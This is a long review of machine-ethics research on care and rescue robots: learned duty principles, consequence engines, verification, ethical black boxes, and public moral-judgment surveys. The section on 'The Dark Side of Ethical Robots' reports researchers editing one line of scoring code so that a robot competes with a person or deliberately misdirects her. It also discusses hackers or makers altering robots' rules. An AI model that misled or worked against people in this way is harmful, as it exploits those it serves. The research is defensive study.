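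In a further case, the patient needed a comfort medicine but did not respond to the reminder at all, and the ethicist judged that someone should be told. The scores for this case again contradicted those of an earlier one, so the ethicist added a duty to maximise interaction.

The rule also makes the robot notify whenever notifying is better on harm, however firmly the patient has refused, which its users might not expect. It would report the man who refuses antibiotics for religious reasons, although MedEthEx advises accepting his decision. The two results are compatible, since a doctor who receives the report can still respect his wishes. But the autonomy scale in this example runs only from −1 to +1, so a refusal based on a lifelong conviction can get the same score as one based on a passing mood.

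### Putting the principle in a robot

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons describe their first Nao robot. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest expected benefit and how long it would take to lose it. The robot uses these figures to update its duty scores as time passes. It can find the patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and email the overseer, but it sends the email only when the patient could be harmed or lose a considerable benefit.

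The doctor's entries matter as much as the ethicists' rule. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) gives "none, some or considerable" as examples of levels of harm. If a cautious doctor entered "considerable" for a harmless vitamin, the robot would report a patient's refusals when it should respect them.

The Andersons also imagined a more capable robot called EthEl, which does rounds in an assisted-living home. A resident who is busy talking puts off taking a medicine meant for his comfort, and EthEl accepts this. When the medicine is due again, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without it. The resident ignores the second reminder, so EthEl explains the danger and then tells a nurse. EthEl picks the best action available at each moment, whereas a robot constitution mainly checks actions that a planner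 has already proposed.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) applied a version of this idea to a simulated robot and a physical one. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) describe an eldercare robot of this kind with ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication", six possible actions, seven duties and a principle with ten clauses. A decision tree, a series of branching questions, turns the perceptions into scores. The team derived the tree from examples provided by the project's ethicist.

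The table shows the scores when the battery is full, the medicine is due, and the patient has refused it after a reminder. It lists the actions in the order the principle ranks them. Every action scores zero on the two duties not shown, which concern a lack of interaction and long immobility.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
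| Warn the patient | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A warning tells the patient that the robot will notify the overseer if the refusal continues. Warning ranks above notifying at once because it is 1 point better on autonomy and equal on everything else. It also ranks above looking for another task, even though that is 2 points better on doing good, because one clause allows an action to be 2 points worse on doing good if it is at least 1 point better on harm and stays within limits on two other duties.

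Once the patient has refused, a second reminder ranks last among the robot's actions, although the first reminder ranked best a moment earlier. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), when the medicine is due, reminding scores +1 for keeping commitments and every other action scores −1. After the refusal, reminding scores −1 for the same duty. The principle doesn't explain this change, because the scores come from the decision tree.

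This weakens one of the main arguments for the approach, that a robot with an explicit principle can justify what it does. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the original program couldn't explain its actions, because much of its knowledge was implicit. They rebuilt each decision as a formal debate in which the case for one action can defeat the case for another on the basis of a clause in the principle. The robot could then explain why warning was preferable to notifying, but not why notifying scores −2 for autonomy, because the ethicist set that score.

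Running the program on a real robot shows that a learned principle can control a machine, but only a trial with older people who live with the robot could show whether they would take more of their medicine or feel watched. The principle can also rank only the six actions on its list, which don't include asking why the patient refused. A good nurse would probably ask that first, since the tablets may be making the patient sick.

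### The ethical Turing test

To check GenEth's principles, the Andersons adapted Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas and counted how often the ethicists chose the same action as the program. The dilemmas covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and cars that can take over from their drivers. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the program's. At least three of the five ethicists agreed with the program on each dilemma.

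The figure is less impressive than it looks. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so they agreed about 85% of the time. The program had also learned from 60% of the questions, and its rule has to fit every case it learns from, so those questions tested whether other ethicists agreed with the original judgments. Only the remaining 40%, about 11 questions, tested whether the rule extends well to new cases.

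The Andersons suggest they could raise the score by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. That would probably work, but the ethicists would then know which considerations to think about. Deciding what matters in a situation is a large part of moral judgment, so the reworded test would measure less of that judgment.

The disagreements were most common over whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again, the dilemma for which the team had built MedEthEx. The Andersons say a machine is less likely to be making that decision. The test also did not cover the later ten-clause principle, so the 88% does not apply to the eldercare robot.

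### Why ethicists

Anderson and Anderson argue in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* that robot makers can rely on ethicists because these experts agree more often than their public arguments suggest. People discuss hard moral questions and forget the settled ones, they say, much as disasters crowd out happier stories in the news. They add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. A robot also works in a limited setting, so its makers don't need a universal moral theory.

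One objection is that ethicists disagree about fundamentals. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means choosing an action whose likely effect on well-being is good enough. Such a machine would count a patient's autonomy only to the extent that overriding it made someone worse off. The Andersons reject single-duty theories because they conflict with the intuitions of most ethicists, for example that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Someone who doesn't trust those intuitions has little reason to accept their argument.

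The Andersons reply that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. This limit is sensible but hard to meet, because a care robot with no agreed rule for handling a refusal still has to do something, and even leaving the room is a choice. Its designers would have to give it a default, such as calling a nurse, and decide how often it may do so. The Andersons also argue that GenEth makes disagreements easier to discuss, because it shows whether two ethicists differ over which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how much weight each deserves.

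A harder objection to answer is that the choice of duties and scores settles much of the outcome before any learning begins. The Andersons can say that GenEth starts without duties and adds one only when a case requires it. But that moves the choice from the programmer to the ethicist. When two cases in the medication example had the same scores, the ethicist could have changed one of the judgments or found a new feature instead of widening the scale for benefit. Widening it was a moral decision, and it produced a different rule. GenEth does record such choices, so a critic can find the case behind a clause and dispute it.

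The "consensus" can also come from only a few people. For MedEthEx, it came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, whose views the team says reflect a general consensus. That may be enough for a prototype, but a company that sold robots to thousands of care homes would need many more judges, including some who hadn't helped design the system.

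Ethicists have an advantage in judging such cases because they notice relevant differences between them and are used to defending their judgments. But patients know better what it is like to have a machine report them to a doctor, and nurses know how often a refusal means something other than "no". Lay people's judgments are another possible source. *Robot Be Good* mentions a 2005 proposal by Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki to search the web for what people have considered acceptable and calculate answers from that. This would include many more people, but also any prejudices they had posted online. For a care robot, it would be better if patients and nurses helped choose the duties and cases, and ethicists tested the resulting rule for inconsistencies.

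If the robot respects a patient's refusal and the patient then collapses, an investigator can also use the record to check the doctor's entries, the scores, the clause that determined the robot's choice and the cases behind that clause. Finding a wrong number would not settle whether the doctor, the ethicist or the maker is responsible for it.

### Later work

Other researchers have adapted the approach. METHAD, a program that gives advice on medical ethics, uses the same kind of prima facie principles as MedEthEx, but replaces the learned clauses with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of causal links between the features of a medical case. Chen, Arkin and colleagues still use cases to guide a robot in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, but take them from several ethical frameworks because people do not agree on a correct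 moral theory.

In a copy saved in November 2025, the list of projects on the Andersons' site, Machine Ethics, included none that began after 2022 and none about language models. One project, begun in 2020, is about including public opinion in policy decisions.

A language model could help turn real situations into scores, which is the hardest practical part of the method. The eldercare robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions, and a patient's remark such as "not with my stomach like this" fits none of them well. A language model could interpret the remark and estimate the harm of a missed dose, and a learned principle could then compare the actions. People could still read the principle's clauses and trace them to judged cases.

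The risk is that the errors would then be in the model's estimates. In the medication example, the robot respects the refusal if notifying is 2 points better on benefit, and reports it if notifying is 4 points better. If the model exaggerated the benefit of every medicine, a robot that would have respected most refusals would report them under the same rule. Developers would therefore need to test the model's scores against those of doctors and patients, as well as testing the rule against ethicists' judgments.

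## The consequence engine: a robot that simulates outcomes before it acts

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots that score their possible actions by simulation, rather than with a decision tree as the Andersons' eldercare robot does. Before the robot moves, a program called a consequence engine predicts what each possible move would do to the robot and to the people near it. A rule then blocks or favours moves according to these predictions. *How ethical is your ethical robot*, an article on the robotics news site Robohub, gives Winfield's practical reason for this design, which is that a machine can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics rest on duty or virtue.

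### One round of the loop

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a loop that runs every half second:

1. The robot reads its own position and heading, and those of anyone nearby.
2. The engine takes each move the robot could make next and simulates the following ten seconds. It assumes that the other person keeps going in a straight line at the same speed.
3. It gives each simulated result two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the person. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a probable fall into a hole.
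4. A rule compares the scores and passes the acceptable moves to the robot's ordinary controller, which carries one out.

Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and only the robot has detected it. The robot has four possible moves.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
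| Go straight on | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 | They collide gently before the person reaches the hole |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move with the lowest danger score for the person. Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 10 and 4, so the robot turns right, even though this causes a bump. If the person had been walking away from the hole and out of the robot's reach, all four of their scores would have been 0. The robot could then have made any move except going straight into the hole.

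Winfield and his co-authors point out how closely this matches Asimov's First Law, including the clause about inaction. It is also as rigid as the law. Once the person's scores differ at all, the engine ignores the danger to the robot, so the robot would drive into the hole to spare someone a gentle bump if it had no other way to avoid one. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine in a simpler form in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* and acknowledged that it cannot make an exception for such a case.

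The robot's choice also depends on the score given to each harm. The rebuilt engine adds up the scores for everyone affected. With the 2014 scores, bumping three people would total 12 and letting one person fall into the hole would total 10, so the robot would let the person fall. Probably nobody would defend that choice, but it follows from scoring a bump as 4 instead of 1.

### The robot that saved neither

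The 2014 team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena about two metres wide. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. One e-puck had the consequence engine, and others stood in for people. The stand-ins could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. A laptop ran the simulations about 600 times faster than real time, fast enough to test some 30 moves in each round. Because there were so many moves, the team scored them with a formula. One term drew the robot towards its goal, and a stronger one drew it towards any stand-in in danger.

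On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot left its route and cut across the stand-in's path, making it swerve away. This also worked in every run.

The team then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times and both 3 times. It saved neither in the other 14 runs, although it had enough time to save one. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, found from the videos that it failed because it dithered. It set off towards one stand-in, detected the danger to the other, turned round and arrived too late for both.

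The engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no memory of its last choice. When two people are in almost equal danger, a tiny change in position can reverse the ranking, and the robot loses time with each reversal. Its successes were due to chance. No two runs began in exactly the same way, and sometimes the robot detected the danger to one stand-in early enough to reach it before the other became a distraction.

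To stop the dithering, the robot needs a way to break ties and a rule to keep going until the person is safe or out of reach. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already described this solution in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal evils picks one at random and sticks to it.

The Bristol team deliberately added no such rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom a robot saves. That is a good reason not to program the robot to prefer children, say, or its owner, but a weaker reason not to make it stick with a choice. Choosing someone at random and sticking with that choice favours nobody, and would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 failures. Leaving this out revealed something interesting in the experiment, but in a product it would also be a bad moral decision.

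### The version on humanoids

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), Vanderelst and Winfield moved the idea to Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons had also used. One Nao had an "ethical layer" on top of its normal controller, and a second stood in for a person. The arena held two small tables, and the researchers designated one as dangerous.

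The robot guesses which table the person is heading for from the direction of their gaze. It then considers at most five destinations: the two tables and three points on the person's expected path. For each one, it predicts where both of them will end up and calculates the person's safety as

*safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))*

where *d* is the person's final distance from the dangerous table in metres. The result is about 0.08 at the table itself, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the person's safety is 0.75 or less, which means ending up within about 36 cm of the danger, that figure alone is the score for the move. Above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it is obeying an order, and obedience counts for more.

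Four experiments tested whether this scoring reproduces the ranking of Asimov's laws. With no order and nobody in danger, the robot went to the safe table instead of its original destination, the dangerous one. When the stand-in ordered it to the dangerous table, it went. When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot got in the way. In the last experiment, the robot had also been ordered to go to the other table, and it stopped the stand-in before obeying.

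This robot overrides its current course only if the best move scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which reduces pointless switching. The margin might not solve the dilemma with two people, which the researchers did not repeat on the Naos. If both people were in equal danger, the two rescues might score within 0.2 of each other, and the robot could continue towards its original goal.

The rescues also depended on a human stand-in that was slow and easy to stop. It walked at about 3 cm per second, compared with the robot's 8, and always stopped when the robot came within half a metre. A real person would walk far faster, and might step round a robot 60 cm tall or trip over it. They might also know about the danger and have a reason to approach it. Vanderelst and Winfield say the model of the human is potentially the hardest part to build. They expect a robot with a narrow job to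 need only a narrow model, such as that of RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a person is while it lifts them out of bed.

### Whoever edits the scoring sets the code

The same two researchers then showed that a helpful robot differs little from a harmful one. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) reports experiments in which a Nao robot had information on which of two floor buttons would bring a reward, while the stand-in for a human had to guess. When the stand-in headed for the wrong button, the Nao waved its arms and pointed to the right one.

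The researchers altered the one line of code that determined whose result counted and whether a good result for the human was desirable. One version became competitive and went to the winning button itself, even if that blocked the human. Another became aggressive. It directed the human away from the right button and did nothing when she was already heading for the wrong one, although it gained nothing by this. All three versions predicted her behaviour in the same way, because a robot needs the same knowledge of people to protect them as to exploit them.

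Whoever can edit the robot's scoring rules controls its moral code, though an ethicist may recommend them. Vanderelst and Winfield consider three such parties. A dishonest manufacturer could profit from vulnerable users by adding rules much subtler than those of the researchers' aggressive robot. In a companion robot, a small scoring bonus for every extra minute of conversation might be enough. An owner or a support engineer could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. A hacker could change the rules in a whole fleet of robots at once, which the researchers regard as the most serious risk.

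Each of their remedies protects against only some of these people. Fixing the rules permanently in the robot stops owners and technicians from changing them, but leaves the maker in sole control. Encryption slows hackers down unless they steal the key. A robot could also check its rules against a secure server, but someone has to decide what happens when the check fails. In an earlier version of the paper (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a failed check disables the robot. In the 2018 version, it disables only the ethical rules, and the robot continues without them. If the failure were a false alarm, the robot would not stop the person walking towards the hole in either version.

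In the 2016 version of the paper, the researchers still advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation governed them. By 2018, they seriously doubted whether anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance. They argued that explicit ethics concentrates a robot's behaviour in a few rules, which gives an attacker an easy target.

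This conclusion goes further than the experiments support. A humanoid that works among people has to predict their movements anyway, so leaving out the ethical rules would not remove the knowledge an attacker could misuse. Keeping the rules in one place also lets an inspector compare them with an approved copy. The experiments better support restricting who can change the scoring and making sure someone else would notice a change.

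### A governor with rules from clinicians

Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech took their robot's rules from medicine. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face until it shows little emotion, and caregivers may then misread the patient or treat them with less respect. Their 2015 paper, *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, proposed a robot that sits in on sessions between patients and caregivers and steps in when someone's dignity is at risk. Shim and Arkin adapted the design from Arkin's earlier "ethical governor" for military robots, which stopped them from firing if an attack would break the laws of war.

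The new governor checks what its sensors detect against six rules instead of simulating the future. The patient should not shout, swear, interrupt, stay silent for too long, or leave before the session ends, and neither person should be in danger. For shouting, the robot measures the patient's normal volume in the first few minutes and reacts if the voice stays well above it for a set time. It might turn its head to the patient and suggest calming down. If several rules apply at once, it follows an order of priority set by an expert.

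A specialist in Parkinson's and occupational therapy reviewed the draft and told the team to put safety above every other rule, make more use of the patient's medical history, and reword interventions that seemed to blame the patient. The last comment exposed a weakness in the sources, since the rules on shouting, swearing and interrupting came partly from a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse.

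Engineers still made many of the decisions. They chose the manuals, and they settled on these six rules partly because a robot could detect violations reliably. They also had to choose the thresholds for volume and silence. Parkinson's often weakens the voice, so a badly chosen threshold could make the robot mistake a symptom for reluctance to talk. Although the project aims to protect the dignity of both people, the robot monitors only the patient for five of the six rules, so a caregiver who shouted would not trigger the rule against shouting.

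Shim reports in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that the team later put the governor on a humanoid, filmed it intervening in staged sessions, and interviewed people outside the clinic, aged 60 or over, about whether its responses were appropriate. The interviews gave the team feedback for revising the rules. However, the interviewees watched the robot on video, which is a much milder experience than having it correct their manners in front of a caregiver.

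### What a proof can cover

A computer can check a consequence engine's ethical rule exhaustively because the engine keeps that rule separate from the rest of the robot. The method, called model checking, explores every state a program can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds, whereas ordinary testing covers only the situations someone thought to try.

Dennis and colleagues applied it to a simulated version of the hole experiment on a five-by-five grid. They proved that a person in danger never falls in if the robot has a safe path to that person. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They also tested the engine by itself, with every combination of four possible outcomes for each of four unnamed actions. It selected an action that would leave a human in the hole only when every other action would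 have done so too.

A proof about a model applies to a real robot only as far as the model resembles it, and another result showed the grid's limits. One of the two simulated people never fell in, while the other fell in with a probability of about 72%, which is very different from the 2014 results. The grid was much cruder than the arena, and the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner.

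In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote the decision rules for a Nao robot as explicit logical statements and built a tool that automatically translates them into a form the model checker can read. They then proved three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws. One property is that the robot chooses a move that takes it further from where it was ordered to go only if the alternative would have put the human in more danger.

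The older idea of a governor left a gap. In Robohub's description, the consequence engine tells the robot only what not to do, and a robot that can only reject moves will let someone fall if its controller never suggests helping. The 2014 robot could intercept people because its engine tested a grid of positions, which would be impractical in a cluttered home. The 2019 robot addresses the gap with a planner that suggests ways to intercept the person, but only when every ordinary option would leave them in danger.

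Exhaustive checking takes much longer when the robot has more moves to compare. With two moves, each proof took less than a minute on a desktop computer and covered 1,192 states. With three moves, the team gave up after a week. They succeeded only by assuming that the comparisons are consistent, so that if one move is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Even then, each proof covered 1.7 million states and took about three days.

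The proofs also take the simulator's comparisons as given. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop for the robot, the robot can follow its priorities perfectly while the person walks into the hole. Bremner and colleagues accept this, saying that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. A proof also doesn't show that those reasons are good, since an aggressive robot's rules could pass the same kind of check if its designer specified aggression.

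The proof also doesn't cover the distance at which the robot treats someone as being in danger. When the team reduced this distance from 1.5 m to 1 m and added a preference for arriving early, the robot intercepted the person much closer to the danger.

*Verification* checks whether a machine follows its specification, while *validation* checks whether the specification is what people want. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical* (2025) discusses the model checking of the consequence engine and the Andersons' comparison of their program with ethicists. The two methods complement each other, since model checking can find bugs that a survey of ethicists would miss, and the survey can show that ethicists reject a rule even when the program follows it correctly. Neither would work well for a robot whose planner is a large neural network, because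 the network has no short list of rules to examine. Engineers could still verify a small separate layer that checks the network's proposals, but they would need to trust the predictions it receives.

### An event recorder for robots

When a robot fails despite such checks, an investigator needs to know what it detected and why it acted. Winfield has long argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which he calls an ethical black box. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft specification. The black box is a device or software that securely records a robot's sensor data, motor activity and control decisions so that people can investigate accidents and near misses.

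The 2019 Nao already had a simple version of this recorder. It stored, with timestamps, the positions of both robots, the possible moves, each move's score and the rule that decided between them. If a care robot with such a recorder failed to stop a resident from falling downstairs, the log might show that the robot had predicted she would stop when it moved in front of her. The fault would then lie in its model of people. If the log instead showed a correct prediction but a strange ranking of the moves, investigators would look at the scoring and at who had last changed it. Anyone who can edit the scoring must therefore have no access to the recorder.

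A recorder is less informative in a robot run by a neural network, because it can save the camera image and the action that followed but not a readable chain of rules between them. Bremner and colleagues similarly say of their own design that sensor records are not enough unless a person can also follow how the robot reached its conclusion.

Access to the robot's log is another difficulty. Bremner and colleagues note that some partly automated cars have recorders, but that manufacturers have let only their own experts see the data. They want outsiders to be able to examine a robot's log, even if the manufacturer fears liability. In a home, the log would also record the residents' movements in detail, so the rules on access would have to protect the residents' privacy as well as help investigators.

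The draft is an open standard. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) explains that anyone can read and use such a standard, as with most of the protocols behind the internet. A small robot maker could therefore adopt the draft without buying a copy, whereas it would have to buy BS 8611. But the draft is a first version offered for discussion, and legislation would be needed to make keeping logs a legal duty.

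## Experiments on what people expect of a robot in a moral dilemma

The Andersons took their robot's principle from ethicists, and Winfield's group wanted ethicists to decide whom a robot should save. A robot maker could instead ask the public, since they will live and work with the machines. Google DeepMind used people's judgments in its ASIMOV benchmark only to score constitutions, not to write them. Psychologists have collected the public's views on robots in moral dilemmas for over a decade, often using a story about a coal mine.

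### The runaway train

In the story, either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" checking the rails in the mine notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering and is heading for a wall. Switching the train to a side rail would save all four but kill a single miner working there in a headset. Philosophers call the switch the utilitarian choice, because it saves the most lives. On a deontological view, killing an innocent person is wrong whatever it achieves.

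The psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made the first such comparison between humans and robots in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, using two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants judged whether it was permissible for a human or robot to sacrifice one person for the good of many, whether the decision was wrong, and how much blame the human or robot deserved. According to the review in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants found the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human, and far fewer thought a robot was wrong to make it. They blamed a human considerably more for acting than for holding back, but blamed a robot almost equally for either.

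Malle and Scheutz's group concluded that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots, but later work supports a narrower claim. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed 127 answers from the first experiment. They reported that 73.5% of participants found the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human, a gap that chance could easily produce. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, put the same dilemma to 1,002 American adults, with quotas to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. The same share, 71.1%, found the sacrifice permissible for the repairman and for the robot. Chen and Xie also cite a 2025 paper by Malle's group, which drew on thirteen studies and found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms.

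Some results point the other way. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues in which people rated an AI's behaviour in a similar dilemma as more immoral and more blameworthy than a human's, whether or not it made the sacrifice. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine.

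A difference in blame has held up better than the difference in norms. When a robot and a person both fail to act, people tend to blame the robot more. Komatsu's team suggests that people excuse a person's hesitation to kill someone because they can easily imagine the reasons for it, but find it harder to imagine a robot's reasons. The effect is small, and individual experiments sometimes fail to detect it.

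In the larger of the two 2021 experiments, participants marked blame on a slider from none to the most possible. A robot that held back got 23.7 points, compared with 14.3 for a human who did the same, but a robot that acted got 42.4. A designer has to compare the robot's two options, and holding back drew less blame. A company that wanted only to avoid blame would therefore build a robot that lets the four miners die, although 52% of the people who judged the robot thought it permissible to save them.

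### What the robot looks like

The 2015 experiments described the robot only in words, so participants had to imagine it. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz added drawings of a stationary AI, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot and a human. The two robots had identical descriptions and differed only in the drawings.

In the first of three experiments, with 633 people, participants blamed the human more for diverting the train (47.9 points) than for leaving it alone (27.8). They blamed the mechanical robot more for leaving it alone (31.4) than for diverting it (24.0). Like the human, the humanoid was blamed less for leaving the train alone than for diverting it, by about 10 points. These results depended on neutral wording. The difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared when the choice was worded as directing the train "toward the single miner"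 instead of switching it onto the side rail.

The evidence that a human shape caused the change is fairly weak. In the direct comparison between the two robots, a gap that large would appear about one time in nine even if appearance had no effect. The second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the pattern, because participants blamed all four agents more for acting than for not acting. The pattern returned in the third experiment, which used 423 people and a different story, but with the drawings the difference between the human and the mechanical robot fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

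Many people find robots that look almost human eerie, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Michael Laakasuo's group in Helsinki asked in *Moral Uncanny Valley* (Laakasuo, 2021) whether something similar happens to moral judgments. Participants read short dilemmas like the one with the train and saw a picture of the decision-maker, which was a human, an ordinary robot, a somewhat humanlike robot called iRobot or a very humanlike one called iClooney. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality*, people considered a decision less ethically sound when a humanoid made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot made the same one.

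Malle and Scheutz measured how blame changes between acting and holding back, while Laakasuo's participants rated the decision itself. The results seem to conflict over whether people judge a humanoid as they would a person, but both could hold. People could blame a humanoid in the same pattern as a human and still rate its decisions worse overall.

If appearance does matter, a maker could change the public's verdict on a robot's decision by changing its casing. That would be a reason not to use such verdicts as rules, since a robot's face has no bearing on whether four lives outweigh one. Malle and Scheutz (2016), in *Inevitable Psychological Mechanisms Triggered by Robot Appearance*, warn that humanlike features can trigger human responses with disconcerting consequences. People may treat the face as a sign of what the robot can understand, even though an engineer can run the same software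 behind a humanlike face or a mechanical one. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge machines more like humans when they think the machines have more agency, roughly the capacity to plan and act.

### The United States and Japan

Komatsu's team expected norms to vary between countries more than blame does. People in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for longer than Americans do, which may make them more reluctant to see one person sacrifice another. The researchers saw no reason for this reluctance to apply to a robot, so they predicted that Japanese participants would give robots more freedom to act than they would give humans.

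They ran two experiments. The first repeated the train story in Japan with about 500 people. The second, in both countries, used a harder case in which the repairman or robot can stop the train by opening a chute to drop a load onto the track. A miner working beside the load would fall with it and die. The table shows how many people found the sacrifice permissible in these experiments, in the 2015 original and in Chen and Xie's survey.

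| Participants, story and year of publication | For a human | For a robot |
|---|---|---|
| United States, switch, 2015 | 65.4% | 73.5% |
| Japan, switch, 2021 | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| Japan, chute, 2021 | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| United States, chute, 2021 | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| United States, switch, 2026 | 71.1% | 71.1% |

Japanese participants gave the robot about 10 points more freedom than the human in both stories, while the Americans made no clear distinction. In the chute story, the two countries differed by 17 points over the human but by only 4 over the robot. Both countries split almost evenly on the robot, with majorities of 50.6% and 54.8%. That is the bigger problem for a designer, because such small majorities give little support for programming a machine to kill someone.

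The Japanese participants in the chute experiment were students with an average age of 21, and the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37, so some of the difference between the two countries' results may come from age or education.

Participants in both countries blamed a robot more than a human for not acting. The difference was larger in Japan. Among the Americans alone, it was too small to rule out chance, partly because the American sample was smaller. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu did not find the same pattern, though it used different methods.

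In the chute experiment, 25.1% of the Americans and 18.7% of the Japanese who read about a robot refused to treat it as a proper target of moral judgment. They wrote, for example, that it was just a robot, or that its designers deserved the blame. The researchers left these people out of the main analysis, which makes sense in a study of how people judge robots when they are willing to judge them. Leaving them out of a survey meant to supply a robot's moral code would be a serious omission, because their view that the robot should not be the one to answer for the decision is an opinion about that code.

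### When the story mentions the programmers

Chen and Xie tested how mentioning the engineers who programmed the robot affects people's judgments. One group judged the repairman and another judged the robot. A third group judged the robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it, and a fourth judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train.

Support for the sacrifice was lower in both new groups. Of those judging the programmed robot, 61.8% considered the sacrifice permissible, as did 62.9% of those judging the engineers, compared with 71.1% of those judging the original robot, whose programmers went unmentioned. On what should happen, 78.7% of those judging the original robot said it should divert the train. For the programmed robot the figure was 68.3%, and 65.3% of those judging the engineers said they should program it to do so. The differences from the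 human repairman on this question were smaller and could be due to chance.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. The first is that an engineer who programs the sacrifice turns a tragic exception into a standing rule for every similar case, and has time to think, unlike a repairman who sees a train heading for four people. The second is that participants may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. In their written answers, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who read nothing about programmers.

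A designer who wants to follow public opinion therefore has to choose among what people expect of a person, of a robot and of a programmer. The last seems the most relevant, since every real robot has a maker and people decide what moral code to give it. Surveys that leave out the maker probably overstate support for the sacrifice. But Chen and Xie did not specify whether their engineers had written an explicit rule or trained a model on data. People might judge a company less strictly for behavior its robot learned from video than for an explicit rule to kill one miner.

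### Drunk swimmers and forced medicine

In the train story, the robot can act or do nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people in total, on a rescue in which the robot had to act. It could save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person, even though this meant saving fewer lives, and a web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result.

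In one version, two drunk people had caused the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* notes that people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard but judged a robot badly for saving the drunk pair. It also describes a case closer to a care robot's work, in which people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's. Yet they allow both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy.

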